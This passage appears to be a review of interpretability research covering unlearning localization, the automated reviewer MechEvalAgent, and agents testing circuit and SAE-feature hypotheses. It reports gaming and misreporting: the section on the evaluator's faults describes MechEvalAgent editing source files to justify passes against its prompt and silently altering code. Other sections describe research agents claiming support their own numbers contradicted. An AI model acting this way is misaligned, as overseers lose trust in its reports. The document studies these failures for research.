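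Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argued in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the kind of localization matters. Causal tracing looks for components that affect the output, but some of these may only extract and format an answer, and editing these would leave the underlying knowledge in place. The researchers instead looked for the MLP layers that look up the fact. Using a dataset of 1,567 athletes, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply.

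The researchers then fine-tuned only the chosen components in three models, editing the same number of weights whether they chose the components by tracing, by fact lookup or at random. Edits based on tracing and similar methods often did no better than updating the whole model. Edits to the lookup layers held up better when the researchers rephrased the prompts as multiple-choice questions, or retrained the model on half of the edited facts to see whether the others came back. The comparison with random components makes this some of the better evidence that localization can help. However, finding the lookup layers took manual analysis that differed between datasets and would be harder to automate than tracing.

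### Does location matter for unlearning?

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model while keeping the rest intact. Many methods first locate the weights that seem to hold the knowledge and update only those. If such a method fails, the localization may have been inaccurate. Three groups removed that uncertainty by deciding in advance which weights would store the knowledge.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, first compared three existing localization methods with a random choice of the same size. The random choice gave a better balance of forgetting and retention on both models tested. They then trained new knowledge into a randomly chosen 10% of the models' value vectors, which are rows of weights in the MLPs. For unlearning, they updated either those vectors (the true location) or a different random 10%. Across two models, four unlearning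 methods and two measures, the true location never had a significant advantage (every p-value was above 0.3). With one common method on Llama 3.1 8B, the balance score was 0.619 for the true location and 0.625 for the random one. They concluded that a model can unlearn the same knowledge by updating different sets of weights.

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to localization. The researchers trained invented people's personal details into chosen weights of models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Existing unlearning methods hardly targeted those weights. In the main experiment, on email addresses in the smaller model, the best method's AUROC for changing the right weights was only 0.515. The researchers compared these methods with OracleGrad, a simple method restricted to the correct weights. They then tried to recover the forgotten details by fine-tuning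 the models on other personal data and prompting them 200 times. Models treated with OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, though the best existing method resisted equally well for phone and driver's license numbers.

The two findings may be compatible. Updating almost any set of weights might be enough to stop a model from producing a fact, while removing the fact well enough to resist retraining might require updating the right set. The main comparison in *LACUNA* cannot establish this, because OracleGrad differs from the other methods in its training objective as well as in which weights it updates. A direct test would run OracleGrad's objective on a random set of weights of the same size and then repeat the attack. This control requires no new hypothesis about how the method could fail, since Lee and colleagues had already published the random-region comparison.

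Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, also knew how each of their synthetic facts had entered the model. Their localization score identified the storage site almost perfectly (AUROC 0.981), but that site was the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 facts, about chance. Updating through LoRA, a small set of added weights, was better for 35 of the 36. This resembles the earlier finding that always choosing the same layer works better than choosing the layer by tracing.

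One proposed method ranks groups of weights by the predicted effect of the actual unlearning step. For a small update *u* restricted to group *g*, the first-order change in a loss is proportional to −⟨∇ℓ_g, u_g⟩, the negative inner product of the group's gradient and update. The score rises with the predicted removal of the target knowledge and falls with predicted damage to everything else. The selections for two closely related unlearning objectives shared only about 14% of their combined members, so the best place to intervene depends on the objective as well as on the fact. With a later step that can revise the selection during training, the method had a higher average than its rivals in 19 of 20 comparisons, though several of the margins were near zero.

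Where the unwanted knowledge is stored may also matter less than how much structure it shares with the model's other knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the three unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. Models with less entangled knowledge gave a better balance of forgetting and retention with all three.

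## An automated reviewer for interpretability papers

Tan (2025) argued in a talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, that language-model agents could already run interpretability experiments on request and that reviewing their results was the harder problem. He also called the field a "dream problem" for research agents, because most of its experiments run entirely on a computer and can test causal claims.

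Tan and his colleagues built MechEvalAgent, a language-model agent that reviews an interpretability project by running its code as well as reading its report. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai et al., ICML 2026) describes how the agent works and compares its verdicts with those of human experts.

### What the agent reads and runs

Research agents leave behind very different mixtures of reports and scripts, so MechEvalAgent requires the same four things from each project:

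- a plan, with the hypothesis, the method, the expected results and any later changes
- the code
- a walkthrough that explains what the code does and how to run it
- a report with the results and conclusions

In an earlier blog post, *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025), the developers argue for keeping the record of failed attempts too. Papers usually omit failed attempts, but these show whether a research agent changed its hypothesis when the results went against it.

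MechEvalAgent judges each project on coherence, reproducibility and generalizability. Coherence means that the plan, code, results and conclusions match one another. If a research agent produced the project, MechEvalAgent also reads the original prompt and checks whether the agent pursued its stated goal.

To check reproducibility, the reviewer first runs the code. A new session of the same model then repeats the experiments from the plan and the code, without seeing the report, so it can't copy the conclusions. A separate step compares the new and original results.

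To check generalizability, the agent has up to three attempts to find another model, dataset or task on which to test the finding. In an earlier version, a "question designer" wrote new scenarios, and the developers checked whether an agent that had read the finding could predict what would happen in them. The developers concede in their blog post that the question designer "often misses the point".

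### The checklist

The three dimensions contain 23 pass-or-fail items. MechEvalAgent reviews each project three times, and an item passes only if it passes in all three runs. Many of the projects look for a circuit, a set of model parts that together produce a behaviour. The table shows how often the items failed across the study's 30 projects.

| Group | Condition for a pass | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
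| Consistency | Conclusions match the recorded results | 3.3% |
| Consistency | The code carries out every step of the plan | 23.3% |
| Consistency | Effects are clearly large relative to a baseline or to normal variation | 6.7% |
| Consistency | The report justifies its design choices and conclusions | 23.3% |
| Consistency | Main results come with error bars or significance tests | 80.0% |
| Instruction following | Goal and method match the prompt, and tests confirm what each circuit component does (4 items) | 5–10% |
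| Execution | The code runs without errors | 73.3% |
| Execution | The code computes what its description promises | 66.7% |
| Execution | No part repeats another without adding information | 63.3% |
| Execution | Every part serves the project's goal | 36.7% |
| Replication | Another session can rebuild the experiment and its software, with stable results (4 items) | 0–3.3% |
| Replication | New results fall within 5% of the originals | 36.7% |
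| Replication | New conclusions agree with the old and add nothing unsupported (2 items) | 0–3.3% |
| Generalizability | The finding holds for at least one example on a new model | 10.0% |
| Generalizability | The finding holds for at least one new data example | 3.3% |
| Generalizability | A new method also works on a similar task | 3.3% |

All 20 projects by research agents failed the item on error bars and significance tests, compared with 4 of the 10 by people. The failure rates for code make it look worse than it is, because research agents often make an error early, such as giving an array the wrong shape, and fix it in a later block of code.

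Under the sorting rule, nearly all the items are routine checks. Repeating an experiment and reporting error bars were standard practice long before 2026, and the agent can check for both without suspecting a particular flaw. Some items have a clear pass threshold, such as the 5% tolerance, while others require judgment, such as whether the report justifies a conclusion. The generalizability items are closer to adapted checks, since the agent has to choose the new model or data and work out what the finding predicts there. None of the items is a new falsification test, because the list is the same for every project.

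### How its verdicts compare with those of experts

Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on three groups of ten projects:

- **Replications.** A research agent repeated a known result. One example is the circuit that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".
- **Open questions.** A research agent investigated something with no established answer, such as how a model represents sarcasm.
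- **Human-written repositories.** Researchers had published the code with a paper. One of the ten was the repository for ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues.

One expert reviewed each project with the same checklist. Each review, including running the code, took 2.2 hours on average, ranging from 1 hour for a replication to 3.35 hours for a human-written repository. MechEvalAgent typically took less than 30 minutes for a research agent's project and about an hour for a human-written one.

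MechEvalAgent's verdict matched the expert's on 86.4% of items for the replications and 80.5% for each of the other groups. As a baseline, two reviewers who each passed a random three quarters of the items, about the share MechEvalAgent passed, would agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of them.

Failures are more informative than overall agreement. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 failures the experts found (77%), missed the other 20, and reported 51 that the experts had not. These counts are approximate, because the per-project averages elsewhere in the paper imply about 68 failures found only by the agent and 17 found only by the experts.

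Some of the extra failures are minor. The agent and the experts agreed on the repeated-code item for only 30–40% of projects, which leaves about 20 disagreements. The agent marked a failure when a research agent had copied a block of code to run it on different inputs, and the experts did not. Untidy code therefore probably accounts for a good share of the 51.

The three experts who judged MechEvalAgent all co-wrote the paper, so they had an interest in the agent's success. Since only one expert reviewed each project, the study can't show how often two experts would have disagreed. The experts rated the agent's written reasons above 4 out of 5 on average, but this rating has the same weakness.

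Bai and colleagues also tested two restricted versions of the agent, one that could read only the report and one that could read every file but not run the code. Agreement with the experts fell to about 45%, mainly because the restricted versions failed too many items. Without running code, the agent failed 87–90% of projects on each generalizability item, compared with 3–10% for the full version. The agreement figures are not entirely comparable, because the researchers left the consistency items out of the scoring for the version that could not run code, and the full agent agreed with the experts 90–100% of the time on most of those items.

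Running code also changes verdicts outside interpretability, though the measured effect is smaller. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated reviewer for machine-learning papers in general. Removing the evidence that came from running code changed 17% of the reviewer's verdicts on individual claims, more than removing any other single source of evidence.

### Two reports that contradicted their own results

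One research agent had to replicate the well-known circuit from the "John and Mary" example. The usual measure is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The research agent computed this difference for its proposed circuit and divided it by the difference for the full model. A working circuit should keep most of the difference, but this one scored −4.2%, which means it slightly favoured the wrong name. The research agent still wrote that the circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis.

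MechEvalAgent failed this project on four of the five consistency items and passed it only on carrying out the plan. It noted the contradiction, some arbitrary thresholds and the lack of error bars, while the human expert wrote only that the justification was insufficient. But MechEvalAgent went too far in describing the circuit as worse than random. A circuit that contributed nothing would score about 0%, and without error bars we can't tell whether −4.2% is really lower. Bai and colleagues suggest that the research agent may have remembered the published work from its training data and written the conclusion it expected.

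The second project had no known answer for the research agent to remember. The agent claimed to have found a circuit that a model uses to recognize that a given text does not answer a question. It tested the circuit by disabling its parts, but this had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random parts, whereas disabling an important circuit should have had a much larger effect. MechEvalAgent reported that this result contradicted the claim, and that the research agent had given no reason for the size of the circuit. The human expert again wrote only that the justification was insufficient.

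In both projects, the research agent had already produced the evidence against its own claim, including a random baseline in the second project. MechEvalAgent only had to compare the numbers with the conclusion.

MechEvalAgent found other faults only by repeating the work. In a project on how a model completes acronyms, the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but all three review runs found a discrepancy of more than 8%, with a replicated value of 0.72. The research agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. In another project Tan describes, the "validation" step only checked whether a component was in the research agent's initial list and never tested the model.

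### What people found, and the proposed division of labour

The experts also caught errors that MechEvalAgent missed. In a project on multilingual instructions, the research agent reported a neuron's support value of +0.13 as an average over the whole task, but the figure came from the translation task alone. In another project, the expert wrongly criticized the research agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without justification. MechEvalAgent read the code and found that the switch happened only if the first model failed to load.

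Bai and colleagues propose that people judge novelty, contribution and framing. They cite a 2024 study by Liang and colleagues as evidence that AI reviewers are ten times less likely than people to comment on these. Automated reviewers would do the work that people skip when short of time, such as running the code, comparing its output with the claims and repeating the experiments. Bai and colleagues also suggest that people look more closely at items on which the three runs disagree.

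They say the 20 failures that only the experts found were matters of interpretation and scope. But the neuron example is also a mismatch between a number and its description, which MechEvalAgent is supposed to catch. A human reviewer who left such comparisons entirely to the agent would have missed this mismatch.

### The evaluator's own faults

In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, although its prompt forbade edits. Stricter prompts nearly eliminated this. When instructed to copy and rerun the exact code, it sometimes ran only certain functions or changed the copy without saying so. Any such change means the agent is no longer checking the original work.

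The agent was also reluctant to give negative verdicts. It sometimes played down evidence against a project, and it tended to exploit vague wording in the checklist to assign a pass. Occasionally it was too strict. The prompt stated that a block of code that fixes an earlier error is not redundant, but the agent sometimes failed such blocks even when it had noted that they fixed an error.

Requiring an item to pass all three runs counteracts the leniency, because one strict run is enough to fail it. But a false alarm in any run also fails the item. When Bai and colleagues failed an item only if at least two of the three runs failed it, agreement with the experts rose to 89.4%.

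Claude Code performs all three runs, so they are not fully independent. A fresh session may also misread an ambiguous plan the same way an earlier one did. This weakens the evidence from the replication items, where the new session reached a different conclusion in only about one project in 30. In his 2025 talk, Tan said the team did not know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent. The 2026 comparison with human experts partly addresses this problem, but it is limited by the choice of experts.

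### Which of the earlier failures it could have caught

The analysis below is this reference's own, not that of Bai and colleagues. It considers three works as they stood before anyone exposed their weaknesses: a sparse autoencoder with high automatic interpretability scores, the original study of contrast-consistent search (CCS), and the original study of causal tracing and ROME. It assumes that the code runs and the reports describe it accurately.

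| Checklist item | Autoencoder scores, later exposed by randomized models | CCS, later exposed by distractor words | Tracing, later exposed by the editing comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions match recorded results | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Effects are large relative to a baseline | Fail only if the agent chooses a random model as the baseline | Pass | Pass |
| The report justifies its conclusions | Fail only if the agent questions what the score measures | Fail only if the agent thinks of a rival feature | Fail only if the agent separates storage from editing |
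| Plan, error bars, instructions and code | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| Tests confirm each component's function | Not relevant | Not relevant | Pass, because edits there succeed |
| Replication | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Holds on a new model | Pass, even on a random model | Pass | Pass |
| Holds on new data | Pass | Pass, unless the agent adds a distractor | Pass, unless the agent also traces the new fact |
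| Method works on a similar task | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The baseline item comes closest to catching the problem with the autoencoder scores, but it doesn't specify a baseline, so an agent that compared the scores with guessing would pass the project. The new-model item could mislead the agent. If the agent chose a model with random weights, the autoencoder would score well, and the agent would count this as evidence that the finding generalizes. Heap and colleagues took the same result as evidence that the scores are uninformative.

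CCS would pass the new-data item on any ordinary dataset. The agent would have to add a distractor to make it fail, and would have no reason to add one without a hypothesis about how CCS could fail. The justification item wouldn't help much either, because Burns and colleagues argued for their conclusion, and only an agent that thought of a counterexample would reject their argument.

The weakness in causal tracing would have been easier to find by chance. If the agent had picked a new fact, traced it to layer 18 of GPT-J and then edited it successfully at the default layer 6, the mismatch would have been a hint that the two locations need not coincide. But the item only requires the finding to hold for one example, and a successful edit would appear to satisfy it. MechEvalAgent did review this work, because the ROME repository was among the ten human-written ones. But the faults Bai and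 colleagues give as examples from that group are missing scripts in one repository and an unreadable notebook in another.

The checklist is better suited to catching claims that go beyond the evidence. It might have flagged Korznikov and colleagues' claim that random baselines "match" trained autoencoders, since their significance tests favoured the trained ones in most comparisons. It might also have flagged the medical-probe paper, which concluded from a shuffled-label test that its probe was not reading spurious structure.

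Other automated reviewers also focus on whether claims match their evidence. *Beyond the Text* (2026) introduces ReAgent, which reads and runs a project's code to find inconsistencies with the agent-written paper. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) introduces ARATest, which tests claims against a declaration of their scope and evidence. According to the paper, a pass does not certify the claim, because a reviewer may not notice what the declaration leaves out.

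The randomized-model, distractor and editing tests are now public, so developers could add them to a checklist for similar methods, but the checklist would still cover only failures that someone has already thought of. Bai and colleagues say their agent finds more issues without the checklist, which suggests that the list narrows its search. The extra issues may include more false alarms, and they are harder to score because the agent and the expert no longer answer the same questions. They also might not include a hypothesis like the one that led Farquhar and colleagues to add "Banana" to movie reviews.

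## Interpretability agents testing their own hypotheses

MechEvalAgent's checklist cannot generate new ideas about how a result could be wrong, but research agents might. Some now write explanations of a network's parts and design experiments to test those explanations. Two studies from 2026 record the experiments in enough detail to show what the agents thought of and what they missed.

### An agent that explains circuit components

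Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, studied an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. People had already found the circuits, and the agent had to explain what each component does. Most of the components are attention heads, the units in a layer's attention part that choose which earlier tokens to draw information from. The agent gets 20 prompts for the task and examines one component at a time with three main tools:

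- Attention patterns show which tokens a head draws from.
- The logit lens converts a component's output into probabilities for the next token.
- Activation patching swaps in the component's output from another prompt to see whether the answer changes.

In each round, the agent interprets the latest results, writes down several hypotheses that could explain them, and designs experiments to tell these apart. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then sorted the components into groups with similar roles, without further experiments.

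Haklay and colleagues ran the agent on six published circuits. Two complete the "John and Mary" sentence, in different models. In the other four, a model completes an acronym, picks a year later than a given one, names the colour of an object, or recalls which object is in which box. GPT-5 acted as judge and matched each of the agent's descriptions to a role in the original paper. The agent often agreed with the experts, though seldom completely, and Haklay and colleagues call its performance competitive.

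Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a one-shot baseline. They ran the same tools on 10 prompts, chose the comparison prompts for patching at random, and gave Claude all the results to interpret in a single pass. The baseline scored about as well as the agent, so letting Claude design its own experiments didn't consistently improve the score. Haklay and colleagues attribute this to the score, which compares only final answers and doesn't measure the quality of the investigation. But one would also expect this result if Claude could reach the published answers without the experiments.

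The experiments look sensible. One head in the "John and Mary" circuit draws mostly from the name of the person who receives the gift. After seeing this, the agent tested sentences with verbs other than giving, swapped the order of the names, and added a third person. It also tried "The company and the client discussed terms. The company sent a proposal to". It concluded that the head works only for human names. However, the agent's instructions had told it to design experiments that "refine or falsify" its hypotheses, to try prompts outside the original set, and always to run patching experiments, so testing its ideas was not its own initiative.

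### Did the agent already know the answers?

The "John and Mary" circuit is among the best-known results in interpretability, so Claude's training data probably included descriptions of it. If so, Claude's agreement with the published roles could come from memory. Bai and colleagues had suspected the same of a research agent that claimed to have replicated this circuit, but they did not test this suspicion.

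Haklay and colleagues tested whether Claude had memorized a published circuit by asking what it knew about the circuit, without tools or experimental results. Claude named all 16 heads in five of the six published groups and gave each the right role. Its only errors in these groups were two extra heads in one group. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled part of the circuit. For the task with objects in boxes, Claude said every time that it did not recognize the circuit, but it often guessed a general procedure close to the published one. An agent can therefore score well by informed guessing even when it has not memorized the circuit.

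Reading the agent's transcripts would probably not have exposed the recall, because Claude never mentioned during its analysis that it recognized the task, mostly avoided the published terminology, and made mistakes in its descriptions. *ReproBAIT* (2026) used a language model to screen 72 transcripts from agents that rebuilt biological AI tools, looking for details the agents hadn't been given. It flagged 7 runs as clear recall and 17 as suggestive. Flags were somewhat more common when agents had the full paper, so some may reflect details from the paper rather than recall. Screening can also find only the recall that an agent writes down.

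Claude's ability to recall the circuit does not show that it used this knowledge in its analysis. To find out, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results before Claude saw them:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × randomly shuffled result.

They tested seven values of α from 0 to 1 on the "John and Mary" task in GPT-2. For both the agent and the one-shot baseline, accuracy barely fell at lower values but dropped substantially above 0.7. An agent that relied only on memory would have stayed accurate even at α = 1, so the drop shows that Claude used the results.

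The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9. At α = 0.7, "Mary" keeps about 0.27, while the shuffle may give a random word 0.63. If the random word changes from prompt to prompt, a reader could still notice that the right name keeps appearing. A model that remembered the circuit could also ignore the random words, so either explanation fits the flat part.

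A stronger test would change the system so that the answer the agent remembers is wrong. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated laboratories, changed the true state of a laboratory but kept the agent's briefing exactly the same. The agents' conclusions followed the new state in 8 of the 10 cases that allowed a verdict. A similar test would be easy to run on a language model by swapping the positions of two heads in the same layer, along with all their weights, which leaves the model's output unchanged. An agent that relied on memory would then assign the published role to the wrong head. Haklay and colleagues do not report such a test.

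Under the sorting rule, asking Claude for the answer without experiments was an adapted check. Researchers had already published tests of what language models memorize, and anyone who scores an agent against published findings can routinely include a run without evidence. The noise test was newer and depended on a specific suspicion about how the agent reached its answers.

### When the published answer is doubtful

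Scoring an agent against published work also assumes that the published work is right. An earlier paper described one head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", which draws mainly from the token before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The rate expected by chance in a long passage is much lower, so the label has some basis, but it leaves out most of what the head does.

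They found a similar problem in the box task, where the original paper says a group of 40 heads fetches the right object. On 500 examples, 28 of them gave the right object the most attention less than half the time, and one did so only 2% of the time.

In both tasks, the agent's descriptions disagreed with the published ones, which led people to look more closely. The agent had not seen the published descriptions, so it could not have challenged them itself. A reviewer comparing only final answers would have counted these disagreements as the agent's errors.

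### Scoring groups without a published answer

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs no expert answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. A head's weights fall into two sets. The key and query weights (KQ) determine which tokens it draws from, and the value and output weights (OV) determine what it passes on. The researchers swap each set separately for every pair of heads, on 40 examples, and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change:

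dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ [√JSD_KQ(h₁, h₂) + √JSD_OV(h₁, h₂)]

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities before and after the swap, and it is zero if they don't change. The silhouette score measures how well a grouping of the heads fits these distances. If *a* is a head's average distance to the rest of its own group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group, its silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b). Each head's silhouette ranges from −1 to 1, and the grouping's score is the average over all heads.

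| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups (mean) | One-shot groups (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| John and Mary, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping on every task but usually fell short of the experts. On four of the five tasks, higher-scoring groups tended to agree better with the experts' groups. On object colours, though, the experts' groups scored only 0.02, so either the experts grouped the heads badly or the score misses what the heads have in common. Heads in different layers receive different inputs, so two heads with the same job may not be interchangeable.

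The score also rates only the grouping, not the descriptions, so a false description of a coherent group does not lower it. It covers only attention heads, and the results leave out the task about years, in which four of the twelve components are MLPs. It does not guard against memorization either, since an agent that recalled the experts' groups would get the same score as the experts. Haklay and colleagues present the score as a proof of concept that does not address every pitfall they found.

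### Searching a dictionary for one feature

*SAESCIENTIST-BENCH* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from MechEvalAgent's, tests ten agents on a narrower problem. Each agent receives a concept, such as "cat" or "Portuguese", and has to find the feature that best represents it in an SAE trained on the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT. The SAE for each layer has 131,072 features. The 20 tasks cover 17 concepts, three of which appear at two layers.

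The agents write their own texts, up to 64 per request, and can ask which features are most active on them or how strongly particular features respond. They then submit one feature. Tan and colleagues compare it with a reference feature chosen by people and score it in three ways:

- **Rank** measures how prominent the feature is in the dictionary on texts about the concept. The score is 100 × 2r_ref / (r + r_ref), where r and r_ref are the average ranks of the submitted and reference features.
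- **Selectivity** measures how well the feature separates texts about the concept from confusable and unrelated ones. It is 100 × (2 × AUROC − 1), with a minimum of zero.
- **Steering** measures whether adding the feature's direction to the activations makes the model write about the concept. GPT-4o rates the answers from 0 to 4. The score is the feature's gain over the better of two controls, no intervention and a random direction, as a percentage of the 4 points.

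The overall score is the average of the three. The table shows the reference and six of the ten agents, each averaged over three runs.

| Agent | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
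| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.27 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

The agents came close to the reference on selectivity but reached only about half its steering score. The comparison favours the reference in one respect, because the people who chose it had checked most of the candidates on the texts the benchmark uses for scoring, which the agents never saw.

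The reference is also not always the best feature. For real estate listings, two features that agents submitted had steering effects of 90 and 94, compared with 39 for the reference, although they made 32.5% and 52.5% of the model's answers degenerate. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol's feature steered slightly better than the reference and separated the texts perfectly, yet its rank score was only 3.97 because the formula compares its average rank of about 643 with the reference's 13. A rank of 643 is still within the top 0.5% of the dictionary.

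### The cat that was not a cat

In the "cat" task, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate that was the most active feature on a sentence about a cat. It then wrote control texts that contain the letters "cat" but have nothing to do with the animal.

| Text | Rejected candidate | Feature Opus 5 chose |
|---|---|---|
| My cat sleeps on the windowsill | 32.92 | 30.96 |
| Copycat killer | 44.00 | 1.27 |
| Catalytic converter | 24.54 | 0.00 |

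The two controls show that the rejected candidate does not represent the animal, although it looks slightly better on the first text alone. Opus 5 submitted the other feature, which was also the expert reference.

Tan and colleagues describe the rejected feature as a detector of the substring "cat", but another case in their paper suggests that this is wrong. While looking for a Portuguese feature, Kimi K3 tested a feature with the same number in the dictionary for the same layer. That feature responded at 35.33 to an English text about buying fruit at a market and at 39.75 to the Spanish translation, and neither text contains "cat". The feature may respond to a wide range of ordinary text.

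Opus 5 was therefore right to reject the feature, but the reported controls could not show whether the feature responds to these letters or to almost anything. A control text with neither cats nor the letters would have shown which. This matters if someone later uses the feature's description, because a test can support the right decision and still leave a false explanation in the record.

### Two controls that agents misread

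In the Portuguese task, Opus 5 wrote a short passage about a trip to a bakery and translated it into Spanish and English. This is a good design because the three texts differ in language but not in subject. The feature it chose responded more strongly to the English (4.50) than to the Portuguese (3.81) or the Spanish (1.19), but Opus 5 submitted it anyway. The submission scored 41.7 for selectivity and zero for steering. Kimi K3 wrote similar translations, found a feature that responded at 26.33 to Portuguese and 0.00 to English, and scored 95.0 overall.

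To find a feature for clinical symptoms, GLM-5.2 wrote controls about hospital administration, a drug's chemistry and a customer's complaint about a damaged product, and used them to eliminate several candidates. One candidate responded to a headache but not to a sore throat. Another responded more strongly to the customer's complaint than to real symptoms. GLM-5.2 also wrote a patient history with no symptoms, about a married accountant who does not smoke. Its final candidate's response to this text was 70.25, which GLM-5.2 dismissed as negligible in its report. When the researchers steered the model with this feature and asked it to introduce itself, the model wrote, "I am a 32-year-old male presenting with a history of hypertension".

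In both cases, the agent thought of the right test, ran it, and overlooked a result that contradicted its choice. The two reports that MechEvalAgent caught had the same fault. A program could detect much of it by comparing the feature's response to the target text with its response to each control. In the Portuguese case, it would have been enough to reject any feature that responds more to a control than to the target.

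Other studies found the same weakness. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found that stronger models usually proposed hypotheses based on evidence, but often failed to validate them because their test plans were incomplete or their code did not run. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its own work spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. The researchers had to add a protocol that made it revise each hypothesis after seeing the evidence.

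More testing also did not guarantee a better choice. Claude Opus 5 submitted the expert reference in 25 of its 60 investigations, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 24 of its 60. Opus 5 tested the reference directly but submitted something else in another 27, compared with 9 for Sonnet 5, which more often saw the reference in a list and never tested it. Their overall scores were nearly the same, at 65.41 and 65.04. Some of Opus 5's rejections may have been reasonable, since the reference isn't always the best feature and a better one can score higher.

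### How new were the agents' tests?

By the sorting rule, Opus 5's control for copycats is a routine check with a creative choice of text, rather than a new falsification test. The agents did think of specific ways a candidate could mislead them, and nobody told Opus 5 to look for copycats. However, the task was already to design contrasting texts, and the benchmark's own scoring uses confusable texts of the same kind, such as an English sentence about Portuguese grammar. Researchers also knew well before 2026 that many SAE features respond to single tokens, as Heap and colleagues found in random networks.

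Choosing the right type of control also takes some reasoning. In an experiment that *Failing to Falsify* (2026) adapts for language models, the psychologist Peter Wason showed people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule by proposing other sequences. The rule was that the numbers increase. People who guessed something narrower, such as "even numbers going up by two", could test many sequences that fit their guess without learning that it was wrong. Only 6 of 29 participants announced the right rule on their first attempt, and those who tested more sequences that did not fit their guess tended to find it sooner.

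*FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), which gives language models similar games, adds a later refinement. Only examples outside a guess can refute it if the true rule is broader, but examples inside the guess can refute it if the true rule is narrower. Agents in the feature search met both situations. The rejected "cat" feature responded to more than cats, so only texts without cats could show that the guess was wrong. One candidate for a Portuguese feature responded to only some Portuguese, which GPT-5.6 Sol found by testing more Portuguese texts. The candidate responded at 33.83 to a passage about Sunday mornings but not at all to a request for a restaurant table.

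Sol also found a fault in the expert reference, which responded at 20.96 to the Sunday passage and at 33.67 to an English description of the Portuguese language. Claude Opus 4.8 found a similar fault when the reference responded at 45.58 to a French text about Brazil and at 10.02 to a Portuguese text. Both agents had grounds to prefer another feature. This comes closest to an agent correcting the people who set its task, although both used a standard kind of control.

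In other systems, people supply the types of failure and agents fill in the details. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) prompts adversarial agents to look for leaked data, misleading shortcuts, invalid controls and results that depend on the random seed. ARATest, the claim-testing system in *From Prose to Properties*, leaves less to the agent. People describe a family of experiments, such as repeating a run with new random seeds, and the agent carries them out without inventing the test. In *Mechanist* (2026), one agent proposes hypotheses about a model's mechanisms and another checks the experiments. This separation could reduce an agent's bias toward its own hypothesis, but the second agent still needs an idea of what could be wrong.

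*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that agents do not reliably ask what the evidence would look like if their hypothesis were wrong, and that answering this question when prompted is a different ability. The interpretability studies are consistent with this argument but cannot confirm it, because the agents in both were asked for tests from the start. An experiment that removed only the instruction to falsify would measure how much of the testing depends on that instruction.

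### Proposing falsifying outcomes and finding flaws in papers

Some work from the second half of 2026 tests these abilities outside interpretability. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models 200 groups of related papers and asked each model to propose new studies. Every proposal had to state in advance which observation would prove it wrong. A judge then made 1,200 pairwise comparisons of the proposals without knowing which model had written which. The ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamplings of the data, and it reflected the quality of the proposed tests and metrics more than fluent writing.

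Models differ measurably in how well they specify what outcome would falsify a hypothesis. But the scores only compare models with one another, so even the top-ranked model's tests may still be too weak to catch a real error. The models also chose their own hypotheses. Finding the flaw in someone else's convincing result may be harder, because nothing prompts the model to state what would refute it.

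Studies of flaw-finding in papers come closer to that situation. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave them to frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. Omissions are the more relevant kind of error for interpretability because a missing control is one, though seven cases from one field are weak evidence. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which matter when a reviewer has to follow up every report.

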